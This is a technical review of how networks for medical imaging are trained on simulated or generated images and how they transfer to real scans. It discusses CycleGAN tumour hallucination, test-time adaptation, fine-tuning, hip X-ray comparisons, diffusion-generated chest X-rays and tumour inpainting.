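In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (2018), Cohen, Luck and Honari used simulated brain scans to show that image translation can add or remove tumours. They trained CycleGAN to turn one type of MRI scan (FLAIR) into another (T1). They kept the share of FLAIR images with tumours at half and varied the share of T1 images with tumours from 0 to 100% in 11 steps. CycleGAN removed tumours from diseased brains when no T1 image had one, and added tumours to healthy brains when all of them did. As the share in the T1 training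 set rose, a separate classifier with 80% accuracy found tumours in more of the translated images.

The cycle-consistency term did not prevent this. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, describes evidence that CycleGAN can hide features of the original in the translated image. The return translation can then restore a tumour that is not visible in the translated image.

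Cohen and colleagues warn doctors against interpreting translated images but do not object to training on them. However, translation errors can also harm training. If the translator erases a simulated tumour and the image is still labelled "tumour", the network learns from a wrong label. In Ben-David and colleagues' terms, translation has reduced the divergence between domains (d) but raised the error of the best joint model (λ).

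Feature alignment has the same weakness. Suppose 50% of simulated points belong to tissue B but only 20% of points in a real scan do. If alignment makes the two feature distributions identical, the classifier will label about 50% of the real points as B, so at least about 30% of its labels will be wrong.

Developers have several ways to reduce the danger:

- They can choose simulated images with about the same share of disease as the real ones. This requires an estimate of how common the disease is in the real set, but no labels for individual images.
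- They can penalise a generator for changing an image that is already in the target style, by adding the average of |G(b) − b| to the loss. One SimCol3D team did so after CycleGAN turned a real frame into a completely different simulated one.
- They can tie the translation to known structure, as the colonoscopy methods do with depth. This protects the shape of the bowel but not necessarily the colour or texture of a flat lesion.
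- They can penalise changes inside the outline of each lesion, which the review recommends where outlines exist. Simulated lesions always have one.

The lesion penalty can keep a tumour from disappearing, but it also preserves the tumour's simulated appearance and does not stop new tumours from appearing elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues found the least distortion in a network trained without a discriminator to minimise pixel error on matched pairs. It failed mainly when its training set contained no tumours. This method is hard to use for sim-to-real transfer, though, because matched simulated and real images of the same patient rarely exist.

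### Adjusting to one scan at a time

CycleGAN and ADDA need a collection of real images before the program goes into use. Test-time adaptation needs only the scan in front of it. The developer freezes most of the network and lets a small part adjust to each new scan, often the layers that rescale the features. Since the scan has no label, the adjustment needs another signal, and a common one is the entropy of the network's answers:

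H = −Σ_k p_k × log p_k

Here p_k is the probability that the network gives to tissue k at one point. For two tissues, H is 0.69 if the network gives each a probability of 0.5, and 0.20 if it gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The program averages H over the scan and takes a few steps of

w = w − a × (gradient of the average H with respect to w)

where w stands for the adjustable numbers and a for the step size. The answers become more decisive, on the assumption that a network is usually unsure because the scan looks unfamiliar. But H is also close to zero if the network confidently labels everything as healthy. Keeping w small, taking few steps and starting afresh for each patient limit the damage.

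A simpler version matches each scan's statistics to those of the training data. The threshold program would shift every scan so that its average equals the training average of 120. This would cancel the offset from the hospital's brighter scanner.

The correction assumes that the two tissues are equally common. If a patient scanned on the original machine has 80% tissue A, the average brightness is 108 even though the scan needs no correction. The program then adds 12 to every point, which raises its error from 2.3% to 17%. Unusual anatomy can affect such statistics in the same way as an unusual scanner, and patients with unusual anatomy are often sick.

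### Fine-tuning on a few labelled cases

Labelled real data remove this ambiguity, and sometimes a few examples are enough. If the developer of the threshold program gets four labelled examples of tissue A from the hospital's scanner, their average gives the 15-point offset to within about 5 points. A program that is off by 5 points has an error rate of 3.7%. With 25 labelled examples, the estimate is typically off by 2 points and the error rate is 2.5%, close to the best possible 2.3%.

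So few points are enough because the program has only one number to correct. A network with millions of parameters could memorise a handful of cases, so developers often freeze most of it or update it in small steps. It also helps that the points all came from one scanner with one fixed offset. If the offset varied between patients, 25 points from one person would be much less useful than one point from each of 25 people.

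In *Robust deformable image registration using synthetic data and transfer learning*, Kolenbrander, Maspero and Pluim (2025) pretrained a network on simulated images to align pairs of scans, then fine-tuned it on real scans such as brain MRI and lung CT. The pretrained network needed fewer passes through the data and fewer real examples than one trained from scratch, and its results were the most consistent across datasets. The simulated images had to include random geometric shapes and varied contrast, but no single way of generating them suited every kind of scan.

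Developers can also mix labelled real images into the simulated set from the start. In *Domain Adaptive Sim-to-Real Segmentation of Oropharyngeal Organs*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023) wanted a robot to recognise three structures in the throat while it inserts a breathing tube. They added 10 to 40 real images of a phantom to 1,194 simulated images. After each round of training they ranked the three structures by score and changed the mixture, so that images of the lowest-scoring structure made up half of the real images and images of the highest-scoring one made up a fifth. They used the remaining phantom images for both the ranking and the final test, so the final scores are likely to be optimistic.

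### Specialising to one patient

A program used in surgery needs to work only for the patient being operated on, who usually already has a CT scan. A developer can simulate thousands of X-rays from that scan and use them to train a network to align real X-rays with it. The simulated anatomy then matches the patient's, and only the appearance of the X-rays can differ. The obstacle is that training such a network from scratch takes most of a day for each patient.

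In *Patient-Agnostic Synthetic Pretraining for Efficient Patient-Specific Intraoperative 2D/3D Registration*, Chen and Kong (2026) reduced this to about half an hour. They trained on simulated X-rays of other people, with randomly varied brightness, geometry and visible area, then fine-tuned on up to 20,000 simulated X-rays of the patient. One network makes a first estimate of the C-arm's position. A second network compares the real X-ray with one simulated from that position, and an optimisation program adjusts the position until the two match, which takes about six seconds.

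They tested the method on 366 real X-rays of six cadaver pelvises (the set that Gao and colleagues used) and 20 real X-rays of ten patients undergoing treatment of blood vessels in the brain. The table gives the share of X-rays that the program aligned to within 1 mm.

| Training on the patient's own CT | Time | Cadaver pelvises | Brain patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19.6% | 23.4% |
| Fine-tuning, 10% of the images | 2–4 minutes | 42.4% | 70.0% |
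| Fine-tuning, 25% | 6–8 minutes | 60.9% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuning, 50% | 13–15 minutes | 74.3% | 81.0% |
| Fine-tuning, all images | 28–29 minutes | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| From scratch | about 21 hours | 86.1% | 85.0% |

Without any training on the patient, the program was rarely accurate enough for surgery, and on the worst 5% of pelvic X-rays it was off by more than 22 mm. With full fine-tuning, it was nearly as accurate as when trained from scratch. The brain results come from only 20 X-rays, so differences of a few points there mean little.

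Randomisation during pretraining still helped, even though the anatomy was the patient's own. The fully fine-tuned program aligned 84.7% of the pelvic X-rays with it and 76.2% without it. During fine-tuning, the researchers stopped covering random parts of the image because this would have hidden the structures that the network had to learn.

The half hour does not include pretraining, which a developer has to do only once. Chen and Kong pretrained on the other people in each dataset, either five pelvises or nine heads. Training on so few bodies may partly explain the poor results without fine-tuning, and pretraining on a larger collection of CT scans might shorten the fine-tuning further.

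## A matched comparison of the methods on hip X-rays

Most studies test one or two remedies for the sim-to-real gap on their own patients and networks, so their scores do not show which remedy works best. Gao and colleagues compared all three remedies on the same hip X-rays. They call their preferred combination, realistic simulation with strong domain randomisation, SyntheX.

### Simulated copies of real X-rays

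The comparison uses the cadaver X-rays described earlier. The bodies are three men and three women aged 57 to 94, with 26 to 110 X-rays each, according to *Robust and Accurate Multi-view 2D/3D Image Registration with Differentiable X-ray Rendering* (2025), which uses the same public collection.

For each real X-ray, alignment software computed the C-arm's position relative to the body's CT scan. Gao and colleagues then simulated an X-ray of that scan from the same position. The bones fall on the same pixels in both images, so both can use the same labels, projected from the CT scan. The number of images, the network and its training settings were also the same. Only the appearance of the training images differed, so the experiment measures covariate shift without any concept or prior shift.

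They made the copies with three simulators:

- The naïve simulator assumes one photon energy and one material, and adds no noise or scatter.
- The heuristic simulator also separates air from the body by a threshold on the CT values. This strengthens the contrast between tissues but adds no other physics.
- The realistic simulator is DeepDRR, which adds the physics that the other two omit.

The researchers again held out one cadaver at a time for testing, and also did not use its images to train CycleGAN or ADDA.

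They randomised the training images at two levels. Regular randomisation added noise, changed the brightness curve moderately and cropped each image to 90% of its width and height. Strong randomisation added up to two harsher changes per image from a list of eleven, such as swapping light and dark, blurring, distorting the shape or blanking out a rectangle.

### Results on matched images

The study has two versions with different figures. Gao and colleagues trained a U-Net from scratch for the 2022 version. For the published 2023 version, they used TransUNet, a newer design, and started from a network already trained on other images. The table gives the average landmark error on real X-rays in millimetres.

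| Training images | 2023, regular | 2023, strong | 2022, regular | 2022, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 6.90 | 6.46 | 8.93 | 8.15 |
| Realistic simulation | 7.59 | 6.44 | 12.62 | 9.05 |
| Heuristic simulation | 6.83 | 7.18 | 14.54 | 12.25 |
| Naïve simulation | 8.23 | 10.50 | 16.22 | 20.55 |
| Realistic, CycleGAN | 6.57 | 6.62 | 8.57 | 8.90 |
| Naïve, CycleGAN | 7.35 | 8.66 | 7.63 | 9.29 |
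| Realistic, ADDA | 7.33 | 6.41 | 11.01 | 12.92 |
| Naïve, ADDA | 7.82 | 10.38 | 10.42 | 14.17 |

The two versions' figures also cover different sets of landmarks, so their columns are not directly comparable. The 2022 figures cover the 90% of landmarks on which each network was most confident. The 2023 figures cover every landmark above a fixed confidence threshold, which could favour a network that is rarely confident. The widths of the published confidence intervals imply that each network passed the threshold on roughly 2,600 to 2,900 landmarks, so any such advantage was probably small.

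In the 2023 results with strong randomisation, training on real X-rays, training on realistic simulation, CycleGAN and ADDA all gave errors between 6.4 and 6.6 mm. Each figure has a margin of about 0.3 mm, which is too narrow because it treats thousands of landmarks from six bodies as independent. The four methods are effectively tied, so adaptation gave no measurable improvement over realistic, strongly randomised simulation, although it needs real X-rays and an extra stage of training.

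The choice of method mattered much more for the older network than for TransUNet. With realistic simulation, strong randomisation reduced the older network's error by 3.6 mm and TransUNet's by 1.2 mm. Realistic simulation beat the simpler kinds under strong randomisation, but under regular randomisation TransUNet had a lower landmark error with heuristic images (6.83 mm) than with realistic ones (7.59 mm). This contradicts Gao and colleagues' conclusion that realistic simulation was consistently better.

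Strong randomisation raised the error on naïve images in both versions. Gao and colleagues explain that bones are already faint in naïve images, so further blurring, noise and contrast changes can hide them.

The explanation fits the landmark results better than the outline results. With strong randomisation, TransUNet's Dice score on the naïve images rose from 0.69 to 0.73, but its landmark error also grew. This may be because finding a landmark, such as the tip of a bony ridge, depends on fine detail, whereas the outline of a thigh bone can remain visible through a good deal of blur. CycleGAN, which can restore the missing contrast, raised the Dice score to 0.79. With ADDA, which leaves the images unchanged, the score stayed at 0.73.

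### A larger simulated training set

The matched copies don't use the main advantage of simulation, which is that a developer can make as many images as needed. The set of 10,000 images from 20 other bodies, described earlier, does, but in the 2023 version its lead over real X-rays in landmark error could easily be due to chance.

In the 2022 version, the same comparison gave an error of 6.29 mm for the network trained on simulated images and 8.15 mm for the one trained on real X-rays, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.032). Between versions, the first network's error changed by only 0.3 mm, while the second's fell by 1.7 mm. The earlier advantage of simulated training probably came largely from using a network poorly suited to a few hundred real images, although the new way of choosing landmarks may also have contributed to the change.

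The larger set differed from the real one in size, bodies and C-arm positions as well as in origin. The matched experiment helps to separate these effects:

| Training images, strong randomisation | Landmark error | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 6.46 mm | 0.79 |
| Realistic simulation, matched copies | 6.44 mm | 0.80 |
| Realistic simulation, 10,000 images | 5.95 mm | 0.86 |

Models trained on simulated copies of the real images performed almost the same as models trained on the real images themselves. The larger simulated set improved results because it had more images and more variety, so 10,000 real X-rays of 20 bodies might have done as well or better. With 1,000 simulated images, the Dice score was already 0.82, but the landmark error was 6.61 mm, no better than with real images.

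Rapuri and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later repeated the matched comparison on the 366 X-rays with another network and found no clear advantage for either real or simulated images. They then simulated 500 views of each training body, all within 2.5° of the original viewpoints, and tested the network on only one cadaver, the most difficult. At a medium confidence threshold, the extra views reduced its error from 11.1 to 6.0 mm, compared with 7.4 mm after training on real X-rays. They did not help at the strictest threshold, so they mainly improved the less certain predictions.

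The landmark labels may also be inconsistent. The network trained on the larger simulated set was more accurate than the real-data network on nine of the 14 landmarks and less accurate on five, including all four at the pubic symphysis, the joint at the front of the pelvis. Gao and colleagues suggest that the left and right points there are so close together that they look alike in simulation. However, the error at the upper left point averaged 9.5 mm with a standard deviation of only 3.0 mm. If the predictions were scattered at random around the correct point, the standard deviation would be about half the average. A steady offset is more likely, possibly because people marked this point slightly differently on the 20 training scans than on the six test scans.

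The SyntheX network also worked on another manufacturer's scanner. On 60 X-rays of a seventh cadaver taken with that scanner, it had an error of 6.16 mm and a Dice score of 0.84. Gao and colleagues consider errors of 5 to 6 mm accurate enough to start an alignment program, which then refines the position. In an earlier study, this two-step approach aligned 86% of images to within 1°.

### Where simulation wins and where it loses

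In *FleXray*, Butoi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a network mostly on simulated X-rays and tested it on some of the same cadavers and on seven other collections of real X-rays. The network outlines 60 structures throughout the body. The simulated X-rays were made from the CT scans of about 2,000 people, and real X-rays of arms, hands and feet made up 4% of the training. On 213 X-rays of two cadavers, the network scored 0.915, compared with 0.866 for a network trained on 70 real X-rays of two other cadavers.

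On each of the other seven collections, a network trained on real X-rays from that collection scored 3 to 9 Dice points higher. One of these networks was trained on only 39 leg X-rays, so a small real training set does not by itself make simulation the better choice. Butoi and colleagues attribute the cadaver result to the small training set and the wide range of C-arm angles. Routine X-rays mostly use a few standard views, which a small set can cover.

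On the flexible surgical robot, training on simulated rather than real images more than doubled the Dice score, as reported earlier, but the two networks located the ends of the robot almost equally well, with average errors of 1.10 mm (simulated) and 1.19 mm (real). The label for the robot's body includes 27 small notches, and the network trained on real images evidently found the robot but could not learn its fine shape from about 200 images. The robot was also easier to simulate than a patient, because its design file describes its shape exactly.

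The result was the opposite for COVID-19 lesions in the chest. The table compares the two networks on real patient X-rays. Sensitivity is the share of diseased pixels that the network marked, and precision is the share of marked pixels that were diseased. F1 combines the two and equals the Dice score.

| | Simulated training | Real training |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| Precision | 48.7% | 75.2% |
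| F1 | 54.7% | 73.5% |
| Accuracy | 85.2% | 94.1% |
| Healthy pixels marked as diseased | 12.6% | 3.1% |

Accuracy makes the gap between the two networks look small because most pixels in a chest X-ray are healthy. The network trained on simulated images found as much disease as the other but produced four times as many false positives.

Gao and colleagues blame the mismatch between the labels software made on the CT scans and the labels people made on the real X-rays. People may have missed parts of the lesions on the flat images. The CT scans also came from different patients, possibly at different stages of the disease.

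The scores fit this explanation. If the CT labels include lesions that people cannot see on an X-ray, a network trained on them should mark too much, which lowers precision but not sensitivity. For every 100 diseased pixels in the reference outlines, the simulation-trained network marked about 165 and the other network about 106. But the labels could explain the whole difference only if the CT outlines covered roughly 50% more area than the human ones.

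But a network that mistakes blood vessels or the edge of the heart for disease would produce the same scores. Butoi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence against a general problem with simulated chests. They tested networks on outlining whole lungs in 952 real chest X-rays, three quarters of which showed pneumonia. After they adjusted the outlines to match the test set's labels, which exclude the parts of the lung behind the liver and spleen, the simulation-trained network scored 0.924 and the one trained on real X-rays 0.961. That gap is less than four points, compared with 19 for the lesions. This makes the label explanation more plausible but does not prove it, because lungs are much larger and clearer than lesions. A direct test would be to ask the people who label real X-rays to outline lesions on simulated ones, then compare their outlines with the projected CT labels. Gao and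 colleagues did not measure this mismatch.

### Does realism help?

In the hip study, a more realistic simulator gave better results under strong randomisation. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of two brain imaging studies. In the fetal brain study by Zalevskyi and colleagues, the most realistic simulator gave the worst results, and Billot and colleagues found that matching simulated brain scans more closely to the test scans lowered the scores.

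Bone weakens X-rays more than soft tissue does on every machine, so a model trained on realistic simulated X-rays learns a relationship that also holds in the hospital. In MRI, which tissue looks brighter depends on the type of scan, so a model trained on accurate simulations of one type may learn a relationship that is wrong for another.

The simulators also start from different inputs. DeepDRR projects real CT scans, which contain the uneven texture of bone and tissue. The fetal simulator starts from a map of only seven tissues, so its images lack much of the detail within each tissue. FetalSynthSeg partly restores that detail by subdividing the tissues.

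The networks also rely on different cues. In an X-ray the organs overlap, and the physics determines whether the edge of a bone is visible. If the simulator makes the bone too faint, that edge is missing from the image. In a slice of the brain the tissues lie side by side, so almost any difference in brightness shows the boundary, and the network can also use shape and position.

The fetal study's separate results suggest that realistic simulation fails mainly when the real scans look different from those the simulator was designed to reproduce. The table averages the Dice scores over the two training sets used for each test set.

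| Tested on | Realistic physics | Physics with random tissue properties | Random brightness (SynthSeg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, software A | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| First hospital, software B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Second hospital | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Realistic physics came within about one point of SynthSeg on two test sets and fell 18 points behind on the third. Physics with random tissue properties beat SynthSeg on two of the three. SynthSeg's scores average 0.70, lower than the 0.722 the paper reports, so its lead over randomised physics may be closer to 1.5 points than to four. FetalSynthSeg still did at least as well as randomised physics on every test set.

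Adding randomisation to realistic physics improved results in both the hip and fetal brain studies. Butoi and colleagues found a larger effect. Their network's average Dice score across eight collections of real X-rays was 0.353 without any randomisation of appearance and 0.870 with all of it. Their simulator leaves out scatter and detector effects, much like the simpler simulators in the hip study, but it varies how strongly each organ absorbs X-rays, so bones are not always too faint.

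They tested the effect of realism separately by running some of the simulated X-rays through a general image-editing program to make them look like hospital images. The average score did not change, but editing helped with the lower ribs, which the abdominal organs obscure in the plain simulations. It raised the Dice score by 2.5 points for the fifth rib and 7.4 points for the tenth.

The realism of changes between images can also matter. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026) describes a robot that moves an ultrasound probe according to the images it receives. When the researchers altered the simulator so that moving the probe changed the images differently than in reality, the robot succeeded less often in real trials, even though a standard score for the realism of single images stayed about the same.

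## Training images made by learned generators

A learned generator needs neither a forward model nor hand-chosen ranges of variation, and its images can look very close to real ones. But its training images limit the range of images it can produce, and the labels are less reliable.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

In training, the developer mixes each real image with random noise:

noisy image = √a × real image + √(1 − a) × noise

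The number a runs from almost 1 (hardly any noise) to almost 0 (almost all noise). A neural network estimates the noise in the noisy image, and training reduces the error of that estimate. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, a is 0.25 and the noise at that pixel is 0.5. The noisy value is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.87 × 0.5, or about 0.83. If the network estimates the noise correctly, the computer can reverse the calculation and recover 0.8.

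To make a new image from pure noise, the network removes a little of what it estimates to be noise at each step. There is no original image to recover, so the result reflects what was typical of the training images.

Developers control what the network generates by giving it a description of each image during training. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) built the chest X-ray generator RoentGen-v2 this way in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*. Each description gave the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the summary from the radiologist's report. After training, the network can generate an X-ray to match a new description.

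A mask gives control over position. To paint a tumour into a healthy scan, the developer marks a region, and after every step the program restores the original scan everywhere else:

image = mask × generated image + (1 − mask) × original scan

The mask then serves as the tumour's label.

### What a generator can get wrong

RoentGen-v2 was trained on frontal X-rays from one hospital in Boston, of which about 45,000 showed White patients and 2,500 showed Asian patients. The researchers used other programs to check whether each generated image matched the requested age, race and sex, and discarded a prompt after repeated failures. They discarded 9.4% of prompts, nearly all because the race did not match, and ended up with far fewer images of Asian patients than of the other groups. They attribute this to the imbalance in the training data and the lack of direct signs of race in an X-ray.

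When a generator makes an image from a prompt, the label records what the prompt requested, which the image may not show. A classifier trained on real X-rays recognised the requested diseases in RoentGen-v2's images with an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.88 on real images. The automatic check did not cover disease, so some images in the training set were probably labelled with a disease they did not show. Such errors raise λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

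Generated images can also contain features that the prompt did not request. Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, generated ultrasound images of the carotid artery in the neck. They warn that a prompt specifying only an older person may produce an artery with large fatty deposits. A network trained on these images could learn that an artery without deposits means a young patient.

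The same study shows that a plausible image can have the wrong label. The researchers generated 50 pairs of ultrasound images, with one image in each pair meant to show a person with a higher body mass index (BMI), and asked an expert to pick the heavier person. The expert rated the images 4 out of 5 for plausibility but was right on 18 pairs, wrong on 16 and unable to decide on 16. Adding images generated with BMI prompts to real training data still reduced a network's average error in estimating BMI from 1.85 to 1.80 units, so a lower error doesn't prove that the labels were right.

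If a generator is trained on large public collections, its training data may include images that developers later use as test data. Its output could then resemble the test images more than it resembles images of new patients, and the test would underestimate the sim-to-real gap.

### Evidence from 160 studies

The systematic review *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues, *JMIR AI*, 2026) covers 160 studies, published between January 2020 and September 2025, that trained a diagnostic program on generated images and measured its performance. Most of the studies (119) used GANs to generate the images, and 28 used diffusion models.

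Networks trained only on generated images had a median Dice score 10.2% lower than networks trained on real ones, a relative drop that would take a score of 0.80 to about 0.72. Adding generated images to real ones raised the median AUROC by 4.0% and the median Dice score by 1.2%, which would take scores of 0.80 to about 0.83 and 0.81. The reviewers suggest that outlining benefits less because the image and label must match exactly.

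These medians are rough because they give a tiny study the same weight as a large one, and one study can contribute several values. More than 80% of the studies did not fully report their sample sizes and the spread of their results, so the reviewers could not calculate a proper pooled estimate. They judged only 60 studies (38%) to have a low risk of bias and 33 (21%) to have a high one. In many studies, the images used to train the generator may also have overlapped with the test images.

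The review did not cover microscopy, where one result is more favourable. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* describes classifiers that distinguish patients with acute leukaemia from healthy donors. The researchers replaced the real training images with generated ones, 10% at a time, until all the training images were generated. Accuracy and AUROC on real patients remained stable as the share of generated images rose.

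### Adding generated chest X-rays to real ones

Moroianu and colleagues trained the same disease classifier in four ways: on about 66,000 real X-rays from the Boston hospital, on 565,000 images from RoentGen-v2, on a mixture of both, and on the generated images first and then the real ones. They tested the classifiers on more than 137,000 real patient X-rays, some from the same hospital and the rest from four other collections. The table gives the average AUROC across the diagnoses.

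| Real test X-rays | Real only | Generated only | Mixed | Generated, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (same hospital) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH | 0.661 | – | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing real and generated images did not help at the Boston hospital but did help on three of the other four collections. Training on generated images first and real ones afterwards gave the highest score on all five, although its lead over mixing was negligible on CheXpert. One likely reason is that only about a tenth of the images in the mixture were real, while the two-stage method finished training on real images alone.

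The generator had trained on the same hospital's X-rays, so its images added no new patients. But the researchers requested images from every report for each sex and each of four racial groups, and these new combinations of report, sex and race may explain why the gains were larger at other hospitals. The two-stage classifier also had much more training on chest X-rays than the real-only one, which started from a network trained on everyday photographs. The study did not test pretraining on real X-rays from elsewhere, which might have worked just as well.

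A classifier pretrained on generated images needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match the one trained on all 66,000. But RoentGen-v2 had already learned from the full set of X-rays and their reports, so the total reduction in real data was smaller. The reduction would be greater for a hospital that could use a generator trained by someone else.

The researchers also measured how often the classifiers wrongly labeled sick patients as healthy. Across groups defined by sex combined with race or age, the gap between the highest and lowest rates shrank by 19.3% on average. Fairness got worse by another measure on PadChest, where the gap in AUROC between the best and worst groups grew by 6.8%.

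### A general-purpose image model

RoentGen-v2 was trained on tens of thousands of X-rays. Peng and colleagues tested whether a developer could avoid training a generator by using Nano Banana, Google's general-purpose image generator. They used it to generate 300 chest X-rays, half healthy and half with pneumonia, and trained a classifier on 220 of them. They then trained the same classifier on the same number of real X-rays. They repeated the experiment for kidney stones on CT scans.

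For retinal detachment, in which the light-sensitive layer comes away from the back of the eye, researchers compared a network trained on generated photographs with VisionFM, a large model for eye images they had fine-tuned on real photographs. All test images in the table came from real patients or research volunteers.

| Test set | Images | Trained on generated images | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
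| Pneumonia, RSNA collection | 14,863 | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Pneumonia, children | 5,856 | 0.792 | 0.845 |
| Kidney stones | 4,122 | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Retinal detachment, public | 1,149 | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Retinal detachment, private | 141 | 0.663 | 0.628 |

On 50 generated X-rays kept out of training, the pneumonia classifier had an AUROC of 0.994, about 0.12 higher than on the RSNA collection and 0.20 higher than on the children's X-rays. All the generated patients were adults, which may explain part of the sim-to-real gap on the children's X-rays.

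Nano Banana put a watermark on each image, and most of its X-rays showed more of the body than a chest X-ray does. The figures above come from images with the lower 30% cropped off. Without cropping, the AUROC fell to 0.643 on the children's X-rays but only to 0.865 on the RSNA collection. Cropping removed the watermark and corrected the framing at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects on the AUROC. For the eye photographs, where the watermark lay outside the round image of the retina, cropping made no significant difference.

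#### Why the retinal score fell

The network for retinal detachment scored 0.963 on the public photographs and 0.663 on the private ones. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that Nano Banana may have been trained on public medical images. If these included the test photographs, the higher score is too high.

VisionFM's score fell by almost the same amount, from 0.937 to 0.628, although it was fine-tuned on real photographs. The researchers conclude the private set is probably harder. Its photographs came from a health research cohort, where detachments may be subtler than in a public collection of eye diseases. But the similar drop doesn't rule out contamination, because VisionFM may also have trained on public photographs. Photographs taken after both models had finished training would be a cleaner test.

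The private set is also small, with only 30 detached retinas. By a standard approximation, chance can move an AUROC measured on so few cases by about 0.12 in either direction. The true score could plausibly be 0.78, which is still far below 0.963.

#### "Not significantly different" does not mean equal

Peng and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in scores between generated and real training images for pneumonia or kidney stones, which means only that chance could explain the differences they saw. The generated images gave the lower score in all three comparisons. On the RSNA collection, the published margins of error are compatible with generated images doing anything from lowering the score by about 0.07 to raising it by about 0.01. For kidney stones, the range runs from a loss of about 0.22 to a gain of about 0.15.

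To show that generated images are good enough, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a loss in AUROC is acceptable, say 0.02, and collect enough data to rule out a larger one. Peng and colleagues state that they did not design their study to do this. They also limited the real training set to the size of the small generated one, and a hospital with thousands of labelled X-rays would probably do better than an AUROC of 0.908. Although the models had similar AUROCs, they differed in how accurately they estimated each patient's risk. A later section explains how to test this.

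### Tumours painted into healthy scans

*Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis* replaces Hu and colleagues' hand-written tumour rules with a diffusion model that learns from examples. It relies on the observation that tumours under 2 cm look much alike in the liver, pancreas and kidneys. When three radiologists saw small tumours cropped out of CT scans, they identified the organ each came from barely more often than chance.

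A generator trained on liver tumours was used to paint tumours into healthy kidneys, and a network trained on the results found 76.2% of small kidney tumours on scans of real patients. A network trained on real liver tumours found 2.4%, and one trained on tumours drawn by rules found 52.4%. But the generator and the rules tied at 56.3% for small pancreatic tumours, and the rules did better, by 74.1% to 68.8%, when the generator had trained on kidney tumours and the target was the liver.

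Adding generated tumours to real ones raised Dice scores by 4 to 11 points, depending on the organ and the network. Part of this gain may come from the healthy scans into which the program painted the tumours, because the network trained on more people's anatomy.

Sedykh, Ussanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity*, studied kidney tumour segmentation at a hospital with very few labelled tumours. They trained generators on public scans of kidney tumours and used them to paint one tumour into each of 160 tumour-free scans from Tartu University Hospital in Estonia. They then trained segmentation networks on these scans plus 4, 8 or 16 real tumour scans from the hospital, and tested them on scans from 78 other patients there, 38 of whom had tumours.

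The study tested three ways of generating tumours. The first made each slice separately. The second made the slices in order, giving the generator the two previous slices each time. The third made the whole volume at once, which needed about 60 GB of graphics memory, compared with about 5 GB for single slices.

| Training scans | Dice, 4 real scans | False alarms, 4 real scans | Dice, 16 real scans | False alarms, 16 real scans |
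|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.844 | 16.4% | 0.904 | 18.6% |
| Plus separate slices | 0.774 | 17.3% | 0.901 | 15.9% |
| Plus slices in order | 0.855 | 3.0% | 0.939 | 6.4% |
| Plus whole volumes | 0.819 | 2.2% | 0.939 | 6.5% |

Slices generated in order worked as well as whole volumes. The main benefit was fewer false alarms. Extra healthy anatomy can't fully explain this, because the separate slices used the same 160 scans and hardly helped. With only four real scans, the choice of scans mattered more than the method. Across ten random choices of scans, the Dice score with slices generated in order ranged from 0.733 to 0.923.

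The tumours made from separate slices looked realistic one slice at a time, but their brightness jumped between neighbouring slices almost four times as much as in the other two versions. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common realism score, did not reflect this flaw. It compares collections of images by the features that a network extracts from them, and lower is better. The separate slices scored 66.7 and the slices made in order scored 66.0, although of these two only the slices made in order were useful. The whole volumes worked well but had the worst score, 80.8.

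Human judgements of realism are also an unreliable guide to whether generated images are useful for training. In *MATS* (2026), four radiologists each sorted 40 CT scans of a rare pancreatic tumour into real and generated, and were right 56.3% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. In Peng and colleagues' study, a clinician recognised generated chest X-rays with 76% accuracy, yet a classifier trained on these images was fairly good.

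### Tracking tiny devices under X-ray

In *Synthetic X‑ray‑driven tracking and control of miniature medical devices*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) avoided the labelling problem by generating only the part of the image that needs no label. Their system, MicroSyn-X, trains a network to find magnetic devices a few millimetres long as a robot steers them through blood vessels. Some of the devices are soft and stent-shaped, and others are droplets of magnetic liquid that change shape.

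A diffusion model makes an X-ray background from a prompt, such as "lumen inside heart", and a mask showing where the tissue, metal tools and contrast-filled vessels should be. The model was trained on fewer than 20 real images of each kind of tissue. A program then pastes in a device at a random position, size, angle and contrast, and adds noise. The soft devices come from real X-rays taken against a clean background, and the droplets are made from random smooth curves. Because the program places the device, its exact outline is known even if the surrounding tissue is not quite right.

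The researchers tested the network on X-ray videos of devices in pig organs and in live rabbits and rats, but not in patients. The network detected soft devices better than one trained on real images did, especially in dark, noisy videos. On the droplets, it matched the network trained on real images approximately by a lenient measure of overlap and did better by a strict one.

The comparison favoured the simulated images in two ways. The real training images were still pictures from a laboratory X-ray cabinet, while the test videos came from a C-arm, so the network trained on real images was also tested on a kind of data it had not been trained on. The researchers also used the network trained on simulated images to draft the test labels, then checked and corrected them by hand. Small differences in how the outlines were drawn could still favour that network, particularly on the strict measure.

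In one live test, the system followed a device about half a millimetre wide through a rat's main abdominal artery, with the spine behind it in the image. A tracking program rejected the network's implausible detections and estimated the device's position when the network failed to detect it, so successful tracking is weaker evidence about the network than its scores on single images.

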